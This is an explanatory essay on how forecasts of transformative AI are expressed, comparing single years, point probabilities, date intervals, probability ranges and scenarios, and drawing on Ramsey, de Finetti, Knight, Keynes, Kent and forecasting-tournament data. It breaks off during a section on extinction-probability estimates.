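# Point probabilities, ranges and scenarios in forecasts of transformative AI

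## What a forecast of transformative AI can state

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from the American funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and Karnofsky (2016) defined it this way in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A timeline is a forecast of when some stated level of AI will arrive, described as "short" or "long" according to how soon that is. Researchers, AI companies, forecasting websites and think tanks publish timelines, and governments, grant-makers and students choosing careers use them to plan.

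The term "transformative AI" sets a higher bar than it suggests. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) complained that most people took it to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences, and he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history to correct them. The change during the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other on those charts, including those during the Black Death and both world wars. The definition does not require a humanlike machine, and AI that did the work of scientists, or most of the world's paid jobs, would probably qualify. Other forecasters set a different threshold or forecast a narrower milestone, such as the automation of AI research, so a forecast date means little unless the event it refers to is specified.

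Forecasts also differ in the kind of statement they make. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". The philosopher Toby Ord, who quotes him in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), gives 2038 as his middle date for transformative AI, within an interval that runs from 3 to 100 years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story. Readers could not rank these forecasts from earliest to latest even if they all concerned the same milestone.

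### One forecaster, six forms

At the end of 2026, a hypothetical forecaster, Hanna, thinks transformative AI could arrive within a couple of years, will more likely take somewhat longer, and might take most of a century. Plotted over future dates, her probability distribution rises steeply, peaks a few years out and then declines in a long right tail. Most published timelines have roughly this shape because transformative AI cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive almost arbitrarily late.

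To get exact numbers, we can assume her curve is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. We can also assume a median wait of ten years and a spread (the standard deviation of that logarithm) of 1. She could then give someone who asked these answers.

| Form | Hanna's statement |
|---|---|
| Single year | "2036." |
| Point probability | "46% by the end of 2035." |
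| Full distribution | "18% by the end of 2030, 46% by 2035, 63% by 2040, 81% by 2050", and so on for every date |
| Date interval | "80% that it comes between late 2029 and the start of 2063." |
| Probability range | "Somewhere between 24% and 66% by the end of 2035." |
| Scenario | "In 2029 a company automates its own research. By 2030 the government has taken over the project, and then …" |

A forecaster can derive the single year, the point probability and the date interval from the full distribution, but each leaves out most of the information in it. A reader can't tell from "46% by the end of 2035" whether Hanna thinks 2028 is plausible. Surveys often compromise by asking for a few points on the curve. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked AI researchers for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of machines that could do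 most human jobs, and let them answer "never".

A scenario is less closely connected to the curve. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in episode 50 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2026) that the team tried to write down what they thought most likely on large questions, such as timing and the role of government. They then had to fill in details, knowing that each was improbable. The probability of the whole story is therefore tiny, as it would be for any story this detailed. Even ten independent details at 50% each would bring it below one in a thousand. A scenario shows how events might fit together, but it doesn't give the probability that they will unless its writers add a number.

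The probability range is the only one Hanna cannot read off her curve, because the curve gives a single probability, 46%, for the end of 2035.

### Mode, median and mean

The table gives Hanna's median, 2036, which is the date by which she thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving. Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2030, and her mean, the average of all possible dates weighted by their probability, falls in 2043. Any of the three could be called her "best guess", although they come from the same belief and span thirteen years.

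The mode, median and mean would coincide on a symmetrical curve. A long tail separates them and shifts the mean most, because a small chance of a ninety-year wait adds a lot to the average but hardly changes the median. For a lognormal curve with median wait *m* and spread *s*, the mode is *m*·e^(−*s*²) and the mean is *m*·e^(*s*²/2). With Hanna's values, these are 3.7 and 16.5 years. Halving the spread would bring them to 7.8 and 11.3 years. If she put 5% on "never", her median would move about eight months later, but her mean would become infinite, which is one good reason why forecasters rarely give timelines as means.

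The mode has a trap of its own. 2030 is Hanna's likeliest year, but she gives it only about 6.5%, and she thinks it 82% likely that 2030 will end without transformative AI. Somebody who hears "the most likely year is 2030" will probably not take that away from it. (Amodei's "most likely" has a similar looseness: it could mean that no other pair of years was as probable, or that the chance was above a half.)

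The year in the title *AI 2027* was close to its authors' mode. In the winter of 2025–26, after the group had published new forecasts, several newspapers compared that mode with a new median and reported the difference as a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes this comparison. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had indeed moved his median for artificial general intelligence from 2028 to the end of 2030, but the newspapers overstated the delay by about a year.

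A forecaster asked for a single best guess needs to know how errors will be scored, according to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009). The best answer is the mean if the penalty is the square of the error, and the median if it is the absolute size of the error. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the price and always gave its true mean, an "optimist" gave the same high figure every day, and a "pessimist" gave the same figure close to zero every day. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, because the statistician had reported the mean rather than the median.

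The same arithmetic applies to a group's forecasts. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median reply for the 50% year was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Each respondent named a single year from a menu that ran to the year 5000, and a few very distant answers made the mean four decades later than the median. The gap measures disagreement between researchers, not how unsure any one of them was.

### Two things called a range

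Hanna's 80% interval is 33 years wide, which in one sense is an admission that she does not know when transformative AI will arrive. But the interval comes from an exact curve, which also gives a probability of exactly 46% by the end of 2035.

With a wider interval, she is far less sure of the date, but her forecast still gives an equally definite probability of transformative AI by any given year. If the spread of her curve rises from 1 to 1.5, the 80% interval doubles in width and runs from the middle of 2028 to 2095. Her probability for the end of 2035 only moves from 46% to 47%.

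Forecasters give a probability range, by contrast, when they can't settle on one curve. Suppose a colleague asks Hanna why her median wait is ten years rather than six or eighteen, and she finds that nothing in the evidence decides it. Every curve with a median between six and eighteen years looks defensible to her. The six-year curve gives a 66% probability of arrival by the end of 2035 and the eighteen-year curve gives 24%, so she reports "between 24% and 66%". She could get a single number, 45%, by weighting those two curves equally, but she sees no grounds for those weights or any others.

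Uncertainty about an outcome is different from uncertainty about its probability. Before someone tosses a fair coin, the outcome is unknown, but the probability of heads is exactly a half. If someone has bent the coin and nobody has tossed it since, the probability is unclear too. Some people would still say a half, while others would say they have no basis for giving a number. Economists call uncertainty without a well-founded probability Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

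The two kinds of range address different worries. A wide range of dates accounts for the possibility that transformative AI will come much sooner or later than the headline date. Widening it doesn't help if the worry is that the evidence doesn't support any particular probability curve, because the wider range also comes from a particular curve. Much of the argument about "false precision" in timelines seems to me to confuse these two worries.

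Published forecasts do not always make clear which kind they contain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted "a 35-65% chance" that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Taken alone, the phrase could equally mean that each member of the group holds an exact number between 35% and 65% or that the group will not choose a number. Commenting on the same update in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", a range with a definite upper limit but a vague lower one.

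Karnofsky's 2016 forecast is more careful than either. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, by which he meant that he was fairly confident a maximally thorough investigation would arrive at 10% or higher, and highly confident it would arrive at 1% or higher. His forecast is therefore partly about AI and partly about how further thought would change the number. The Redwood Research author's figure of just under 30% comes with a similar but rougher warning that such guesses are unstable on reflection. Warnings like these let a forecaster give an exact number while admitting how easily it could change.

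### When a forecast is informative

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways a weather forecast can be good: it can match what the forecaster believes, match what happens, and benefit the people who use it. An honest forecast can still convey no information, so the first criterion needs replacing when the question is whether a forecast is informative. A forecast of transformative AI is informative if it differs from what a person who knew nothing would say, could turn out wrong, and could change a decision.

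The test against ignorance is hard to apply because no single probability represents ignorance. The usual choice, 50%, leads to odd results, since giving 50% to arrival by 2035 and also to arrival by 2045 implies no chance of arrival in the ten years between. Readers can instead check what a forecast rules out. A range of 0% to 100% rules out nothing, whereas Hanna's curve, though wide, leaves only about 2% for dates after 2100, which many people would dispute.

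A forecast of a single year can be proved wrong, provided the forecaster meant it as a prediction. A single event can refute a probability only if it is 0% or 100%. If 2035 ends without transformative AI, that won't refute Hanna's 46%, and neither would the AI's arrival. Other probabilities have to be judged over many forecasts, by checking whether things given 46% happen about 46% of the time, a property called calibration, but transformative AI arrives once at most. Forecasts of the steps towards it can more readily be shown wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of them and found that nearly everyone, himself included, had predicted slower progress than occurred. Scenarios can also be shown wrong in this way if they include enough claims that can be checked. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s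 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario's measurable claims about 2025 with events and found that progress was roughly 65% as fast as they had written, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

Decisions require less precision from a forecast than one might expect, but they also require other information. Karnofsky's "at least 10%" was very loose, and by 2036 it will be very hard to call it mistaken whatever has happened. Yet by his own account it was important in deciding how highly his organisation ranked AI risk among the causes it might fund. For that purpose it hardly mattered whether the true figure was 12% or 40%. An exact figure may be less useful if it leaves out what a decision-maker needs to know. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) object that an official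 who hears that some event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any course of action would change that chance. They want planners to use forecasts to work out which situations to prepare for, much as a defence ministry prepares for a war that it thinks unlikely.

Hanna took a good deal for granted in drawing her curve, and people who defend different forms of forecast disagree about nearly all of it. She assumed that she could say in advance what would count as the arrival of transformative AI, and that her list of possible futures left out nothing important. She also assumed that the curve reported beliefs she already held, so that she would have drawn the same one if the question had been worded differently. Anyone who wants to rely on her forecast needs a way to tell, before the event, whether her 46% is better than another forecaster's 15%, and it is not obvious that a record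 on nearer and smaller questions can provide one. The most useful form of forecast also depends on the decision it is meant to inform. A funder choosing between two grants may be unable to proceed without a number, while a government drawing up emergency plans might do quite well with a list of situations and no probabilities.

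## The case for a single probability

Defenders of single probabilities for events like the arrival of transformative AI usually start from the subjective view, on which a probability is a credence, a measure of how strongly somebody believes something. The English philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached this view independently in the 1920s and early 1930s. If probabilities were only ever frequencies, Hanna's 46% would be meaningless, because transformative AI has never arrived and will arrive once at most. An insurer who puts a house's yearly risk of fire at one in a thousand has records of houses and fires to count, but Hanna has no such records.

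### Beliefs that show in actions

Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, proposed measuring the strength of a belief by what a person would do, and in particular by the bets they would accept. One of his examples, which *The Next Swan* retells, is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is right but isn't certain. How far the traveller will go to ask someone depends on how confident they are. Suppose the wrong road wastes an hour, and asking a farmer who knows the way takes a quarter of an hour. A traveller who is 50% confident loses half an hour on average by guessing, so they should ask. At 90% confidence the average loss is only six minutes, so they should walk on. A traveller who would spend up to fifteen minutes on asking, and no more, is 75% confident, even if they have never thought of a number.

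The traveller may never pass that crossroads again, so the argument doesn't depend on repetition. De Finetti doubted whether any event is strictly repeatable. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014) explain in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event* that nobody knows the conditions of two trials well enough to be sure they are the same. The insurer's houses have different wiring and owners, and the insurer chose to count them together. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the same reply to people who think unique events can't have probabilities, namely that every event is unique in some way, depending on the class one puts it in. That reply is fair, but an insurer still learns far more from ten thousand houses than Hanna can from the few technological revolutions she might count.

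De Finetti's treatise on probability begins with the words "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". He meant that it exists only in people's minds, as Nau (2001) explains, and he defined it by the rates at which they are willing to bet money. But these rates also depend on how useful money will be in each outcome, and transformative AI is close to a worst case for this definition. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will arrive by the end of 2035 but expects a dollar to be only a third as useful if it does. If all the money changes hands at the end of 2035, this person should pay no more than about 33 cents for a ticket worth $1 if AI has arrived. An observer who read that price as a probability would underestimate the person's confidence by about 27 points. The American statistician Leonard Savage and most later theorists avoided this problem by using imaginary bets whose prizes are equally valuable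 whatever happens. Nobody can place such a bet, so a real wager on AI timelines is weaker evidence of the bettor's beliefs than it appears to be.

### Why the numbers have to add up

If credences are betting prices, some combinations of them guarantee a loss. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.6 that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2035 and 0.6 that it won't. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it arrives, and the same for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells him both for $1.20, exactly one will pay out, so he gets $1 back and loses 20 cents. If both credences were 0.4, he would be willing to sell the same two tickets for 80 cents in total and would then owe $1. He avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $1. Similar bets would guarantee him a loss if he broke other rules of probability, for instance by giving arrival by 2030 a higher credence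 than arrival by 2035.

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the danger only in passing, and people still argue about what he intended it to show. The man could avoid the loss by refusing to bet. But in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript from 1929, Ramsey dropped the psychological reading of his theory and treated the rules as a condition of consistency for anyone who acts to maximise expected utility. On that reading, the man is inconsistent even if nobody offers him the bets, because he values a certain dollar at $1.20 when it comes as two tickets.

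A more serious gap is that the argument assumes he has one price for each ticket, at which he would either buy or sell. When Hanna answers "between 24% and 66%", she might be willing to buy the arrival ticket for 24 cents or less, sell it for 66 cents or more, and do nothing at prices in between. No bookmaker can force a sure loss on her with these two tickets. The philosopher Adam Elga has argued that people like her choose badly over a series of bets, but that conclusion needs a further argument.

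The accuracy argument supports the same rule without involving money. A credence's error is its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Credences of 0.6 that AI will arrive and 0.6 that it won't have a total error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not it arrives. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. The man can therefore be certain that 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate, even if he knows nothing about AI.

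This works for any pair that doesn't add up to 1. If the credences are *a* and *b*, and *e* = *a* + *b* − 1, then subtracting *e*/2 from each lowers the error by *e*²/2 in both outcomes. For example, moving from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3 cuts the error from 0.20 to 0.18 if AI arrives and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it doesn't. Once the pair adds up to 1, any change that lowers the error in one outcome raises it in the other.

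The squaring matters here because with plain distances, 0.6 and 0.6 would tie with 0.5 and 0.5. Distances are usually squared because plain distances reward exaggeration. Someone who was 60% confident would expect the best score from claiming 100%.

Both arguments concern only whether a person's credences are consistent with each other, not whether they match anything about AI. Hanna's 46% and 54% are consistent, but so are 3% and 97%, or 97% and 3%. Ramsey distinguished this "lesser logic" of consistency from a "larger logic" of discovery. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes Dawid and Galavotti, who report that researchers in several fields, including physics and forensic science, suspect that the subjective view is an "anything goes" approach. These researchers would be right if coherence were the only requirement, but a forecaster who wants other people to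 rely on a number also needs evidence for it.

People find it hard even to give coherent probabilities. Jeffrey Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed nearly 1,900 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. For 280 questions, he asked some of them for the chance that a statement was true and others for the chance of its opposite, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010 or the other way round. The two groups' average answers should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 110%, and the total was too high on 244 of the 280 questions. A bookmaker who sold each group bets priced at its average answers would have made ten cents on every dollar paid out.

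In the same surveys, 68% of the officials scored worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. Answering that way is coherent but gives no information about any of the questions. Most of the officials did know something, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit to their scores.

### What readers make of "a serious possibility"

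People attach very different numbers to phrases such as "likely" or "a real possibility", which forecasters may prefer when they think the evidence doesn't support anything more exact. Sherman Kent described in *Words of Estimative Probability* how he discovered this in 1951 at the CIA's Office of National Estimates. An official estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds he had in mind, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour. The official was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much less. Kent then asked the other members of his board, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

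Kent's remedy was a table that tied words to numbers. He first tried eleven grades, decided that his evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions, and settled on five between certainty and impossibility. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. The table had no word for a 15% chance. Although Kent by his own account spent years pestering colleagues about odds, he reserved the word "possible", without any adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate.

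Later evidence mostly supports him. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey whose respondents agreed on "probable" and some of its equivalents but disagreed widely on much else. The CIA veteran Richards Heuer, in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, described an experiment in which 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to sentences that were identical except for the expression of probability. The officers broadly agreed about "better than even" but differed widely over most of the other phrases. Heuer also described an analyst who wrote that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week" and meant a chance of about 30%. A colleague who had helped prepare the article thought it meant about 80%.

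Vague words can also make people who nearly agree think they disagree. Heuer argued for months with a colleague over whether a source was "probably" genuine or "probably" under hostile control. When he asked for a number, the colleague said there was at least a 51% chance of hostile control. Heuer thought there was at least a 51% chance that the source was genuine, and the argument ended.

The best-known case comes from the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, describe how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

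These cases strongly support using numbers instead of words, but offer much weaker support for using a single number instead of a range. Heuer himself recommended putting a figure in brackets after the phrase, and one of his examples was "5 to 20 percent". Numbers also don't improve the underlying judgment. Friedman had a random subset of his officials answer in words while the others gave numbers, and both groups were overconfident. Statements that the first group called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, and statements to which the second group gave a 90% chance of being true were false 43% of the time.

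### What rounding costs

Even if writers and readers agreed on what each phrase meant, a phrase would still cover a range of probabilities, and leaving out where in that range the forecast fell might lose information. Friedman and colleagues measured that loss with data from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, the project's 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

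The researchers gave each forecast a Brier score, which is the squared error from the accuracy argument, averaged over the two outcomes instead of summed. Lower is better, and a constant 50% earns 0.25. They then divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin and scored it again. With three bins, which correspond to "low", "moderate" and "high confidence", 70% and 95% both become 83.3%. Two bins correspond to phrases like "we judge that", which convey little more than that something is more likely than not. The researchers compared average scores question by question to avoid treating hundreds of thousands of overlapping forecasts as independent.

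| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | Increase with seven equal bins | Increase with three bins | Increase with two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Working alone, untrained | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Working in teams, trained | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Coarse categories made every group less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The superforecasters' average loss was 562%, but a few questions with very large losses raised that figure. With two bins, for example, a forecast of 2% becomes 25%. If the event doesn't happen, the score goes from 0.0004 to 0.0625, which is more than 150 times worse, even though both forecasts were below 50%. On the median question, the superforecasters' loss was 142%.

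Rounding therefore loses the most accuracy near the ends of the scale. When the superforecasters' forecasts were rounded into seven bins, their scores worsened by 86% on forecasts below about 14% or above about 86%, but by only 1.8% on forecasts near 50%. Hanna's 46% is near the middle, so if it really is her credence, saying "50%" instead adds just 0.04², or 0.0016, to her expected Brier score. Exactness matters much more for someone who gives AI a 2% chance of arriving by 2035, because a reader who saw only the word "unlikely" would group them with people at 25%.

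The data also suggest a limit to useful precision. In the preprint of the article, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) looked for the smallest number of bins at which rounding did no detectable harm. The average was about six per question for the whole group and about eleven, each roughly nine percentage points wide, for individual superforecasters. The test was deliberately cautious, so the true limit may be finer, but it gives no reason to think that anyone could tell a 46% chance from a 47% one. Rounding to the official American scale, which has seven unequal bins, reduced the whole group's accuracy by only 0.7%. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, conceded in an email to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision "can be real", but insisted that coarse scales lose information that the most accurate forecasters have.

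The tournament's biggest limitation as evidence about AI timelines is that its questions closed soon. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the deadline, while the end of 2035 is about 3,300 days away. The results held for the shorter and longer horizons within the tournament, but the researchers say their data can't show whether precision helps over several years. The tournament therefore gives good grounds for using exact numbers to forecast elections a few months away, but supports using them for transformative AI only by analogy.

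### Numbers without a reference class

Many of the tournament questions had obvious precedents, such as earlier elections and past growth rates. In 2024 Molly Hickman, of the forecasting website Metaculus, defended assigning probabilities to events that lack a clear reference class, a set of similar past cases to count. She was replying to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to inform policy.

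Her main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 11 December 2021, Metaculus published a question on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Four days later, when *Foreign Policy* ran a headline suggesting that Moscow "probably won't move on Ukraine", the forecast stood at 34%, based on about a hundred contributors. On 28 January, when the forecast was 45%, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", the sort of phrase Kent had wanted to ban. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The forecast rose to 70% overnight on 11 February, and Russia invaded on the 24th.

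The 34% was consistent with the same day's headline, since it would count as "probably not" on Kent's table. But it also showed the size of the remaining risk, about one in three, and gave people a scale on which to watch that risk grow. A newspaper reader couldn't tell how much worse January's "distinct possibility" was than December's "probably won't". However, Hickman picked a case in which the number moved toward the actual outcome, and a fair test would also include false alarms. The forecasters also had fresh news of troops and diplomacy to react to, and a deadline about a year away.

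For events with even less precedent, she puts more weight on what people learn by working out a number. She cites the nuclear policy scholar James Acton, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting that year's American election from results before 1804. Acton still thought it worth trying, partly because forecasters have to ask how particular events, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, would change the odds.

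Hickman applies the same idea to AI. She imagines one person who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at about one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of the catastrophe risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%, because they had largely allowed for it already. The numbers make the source of their disagreement much easier to find.

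Single probabilities also let us find a mistake in the example. A 1% chance of an attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe after it, is one in a hundred thousand. That is ten times the total risk the first person started with, so this person must either start with a higher estimate or plan to raise it less after an attack. If the two people had called the risk "negligible" and "worrying", nobody could have caught the error.

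## The case that the numbers have too little behind them

Many critics of AI forecasts would object that Hanna has too little evidence for her 46%, whether or not her credences are coherent. They often borrow a distinction from the economist Frank Knight, who sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921).

Some probabilities come from reasoning alone. Anyone who knows that a die is perfect can work out the chance of a six, and it would be ridiculous to throw it a few hundred thousand times to check. Others come from counting, because nobody can work out from first principles the chance that a building will burn down. Knight called the rest "estimates" and said that there is no valid basis for sorting their cases into classes. His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, who measures what he can and then makes up his mind.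 The decision is so unlike any other that no table of similar cases could give the chance that he is wrong.

Knight cared about this because it affects business. A champagne producer who knows roughly what share of bottles will burst can treat the loss as a cost, like wages. Nobody can turn the danger of a bad factory extension into a predictable cost. In his next chapter, Knight reserved the word "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the kind people can't measure, and he traced business profit to the second kind.

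Knight didn't think the boundary was sharp. Nothing is absolutely unique, so people can always group cases into a class if they accept a loose enough similarity. Somebody could count how many factory extensions had paid off, but Knight found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the result. He thought people more often used a different class, one person's past judgments on all sorts of matters. A firm that promotes a manager because she is usually right relies on a rough frequency of this kind, and so does anyone who trusts a forecaster's track record.

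Scholars disagree about whether Knight thought his estimates were probabilities at all. Milton Friedman took him to mean that some events have no numerical probability, and rejected the idea. Mises Wire quotes Friedman as saying that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, say Friedman misread Knight. They argue that Knight agreed people act as if they had subjective probabilities, and that by "uncertainty" he meant situations in which insurance markets collapse, for instance because insured people take less care. *Knightian uncertainty*, a paper from Harvard Law School, defends the usual reading, that some events have no numerical probability, and gives AI as one possible application.

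Knight's own chapter partly supports both sides. He insisted that business people judge how likely they are to be right and act on that judgment, but he thought it meaningless to speak of such a probability "in an objective sense". If he was right, Hanna really does have a credence of 46%, but there is no correct figure for it to be close to. De Finetti would have agreed, and would have said the same about dice. He and Knight differ on whether a number from a hunch deserves the same standing as one from a fire register.

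### Two ways to reach 50%

Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, went further than Knight. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, and even the weather was only moderately so. But he saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or "the obsolescence of a new invention". People still have to act, so they behave as if they had done the calculation. They assume that the present is a good guide to the future, that current prices are about right, and that everybody else probably knows better. Keynes thought that opinions formed in this way were liable to change suddenly and violently because they had so little basis.

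In earlier work on probability, Keynes had discussed a court case in which a judge estimated a chance under such conditions. A woman had reached the last 50 of a contest that began with 6,000 photographs, then lost her chance at one of 12 prizes because the organiser breached his duty. The organiser argued that her chance was incalculable, since it depended on his own taste. The appeal judge disagreed and put the average chance at about one in four. Keynes, who described the outcome as rough justice, pointed out that the judge could reach this figure only by leaving out some of the evidence. The woman had come top in her district, which plainly improved her chance, but nobody could say by how much.

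Keynes also separated the probability of a statement, which depends on the balance of evidence for and against it, from the *weight* of the evidence, which depends on how much relevant evidence there is. A fair coin and a bent one that nobody has tossed can both get a 50% chance of heads, but the evidence about the bent coin has less weight.

For a single bet, the difference has no effect on the expected winnings, though many people would still rather bet on the known odds, a preference that Daniel Ellsberg made famous. The difference matters when more evidence comes in. Suppose every possible bias of the bent coin is equally likely at the start. After ten heads in a row, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but the bent coin's chance has risen to 11/12, or about 92%. The general formula after *n* heads out of *n* tosses is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Keynes disliked this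 formula because it gives odds of two to one in favour of a generalisation after a single instance, but the contrast between the coins does not depend on the exact figures.

A reader can't tell from a bare "46%" whether it resembles the odds for a fair coin or a guess about a bent one. Forecasts of AI look much more like the second. Kokotajlo moved his median date within about a year of publishing *AI 2027*, and an estimate for a fair coin would not change like that. His earlier date may still have been the right response to what he knew then. Keynes said that more weight does not make an argument more likely to be right, and he doubted that weight had much practical importance. He thought people ought to look for more evidence before acting, but he could not see how they should decide when they had enough.

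### Predicting what nobody knows yet

The philosopher Karl Popper made an argument that would rule out AI timelines altogether if it applied to them. He reasoned that the course of history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Popper thought convincing in itself because, as *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who fully understood in 1957 how the internet would work would already have made the discovery. Masrani used the argument against forecasts of humanity's distant future in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, and other critics have used it against *AI 2027*.

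It does show that nobody can spell out a discovery before making it, but a forecaster can give a probability for the date of a discovery without knowing its content. Suppose a thief is trying the 1,000 combinations of a lock in random order, one every five seconds. An accomplice keeping watch doesn't know the combination, but he knows that the lock will open within about 83 minutes and has a 50% chance of opening within 42, so he could draw a curve as exact as Hanna's.

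Popper's defenders could reply that the accomplice knows how many combinations there are, while nobody knows how many ideas still separate present AI from transformative AI. That is true and a good reason to distrust exact dates, but it is Knight's objection, not Popper's. Popper claimed a logical impossibility, whereas a shortage of evidence is a matter of degree and would shrink if, say, transformative AI turned out to need mostly larger versions of known methods. Popper himself allowed predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. His argument has more force against forecasts of what scientists will discover with transformative AI.

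### Extinction probabilities as grounds for policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), the essay that Hickman was answering, applied the complaint about missing evidence to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, write that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without asking for evidence. People forget to ask when the subject is AI, because a number looks like the product of a method. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic only by appealing to past cases, a theory or personal judgment.

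Past cases help when they resemble the event in question. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to classify. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, notes that a Greek exit from the euro could be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is ever simply correct, but they think that extinction through AI resembles past events far less than a Greek exit would have. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as precedents. They argue that none of these provides any evidence about whether someone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

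A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have data on thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from how frequency varies with energy. For AI, some researchers estimate how much computation the human brain performs and assume that a machine of similar ability would need about as much. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions much shakier than the asteroid ones. They add that such estimates don't address the risk of losing control of AI.

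That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, then gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
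|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Too close to zero to read off the chart | 0.38% | 1% |

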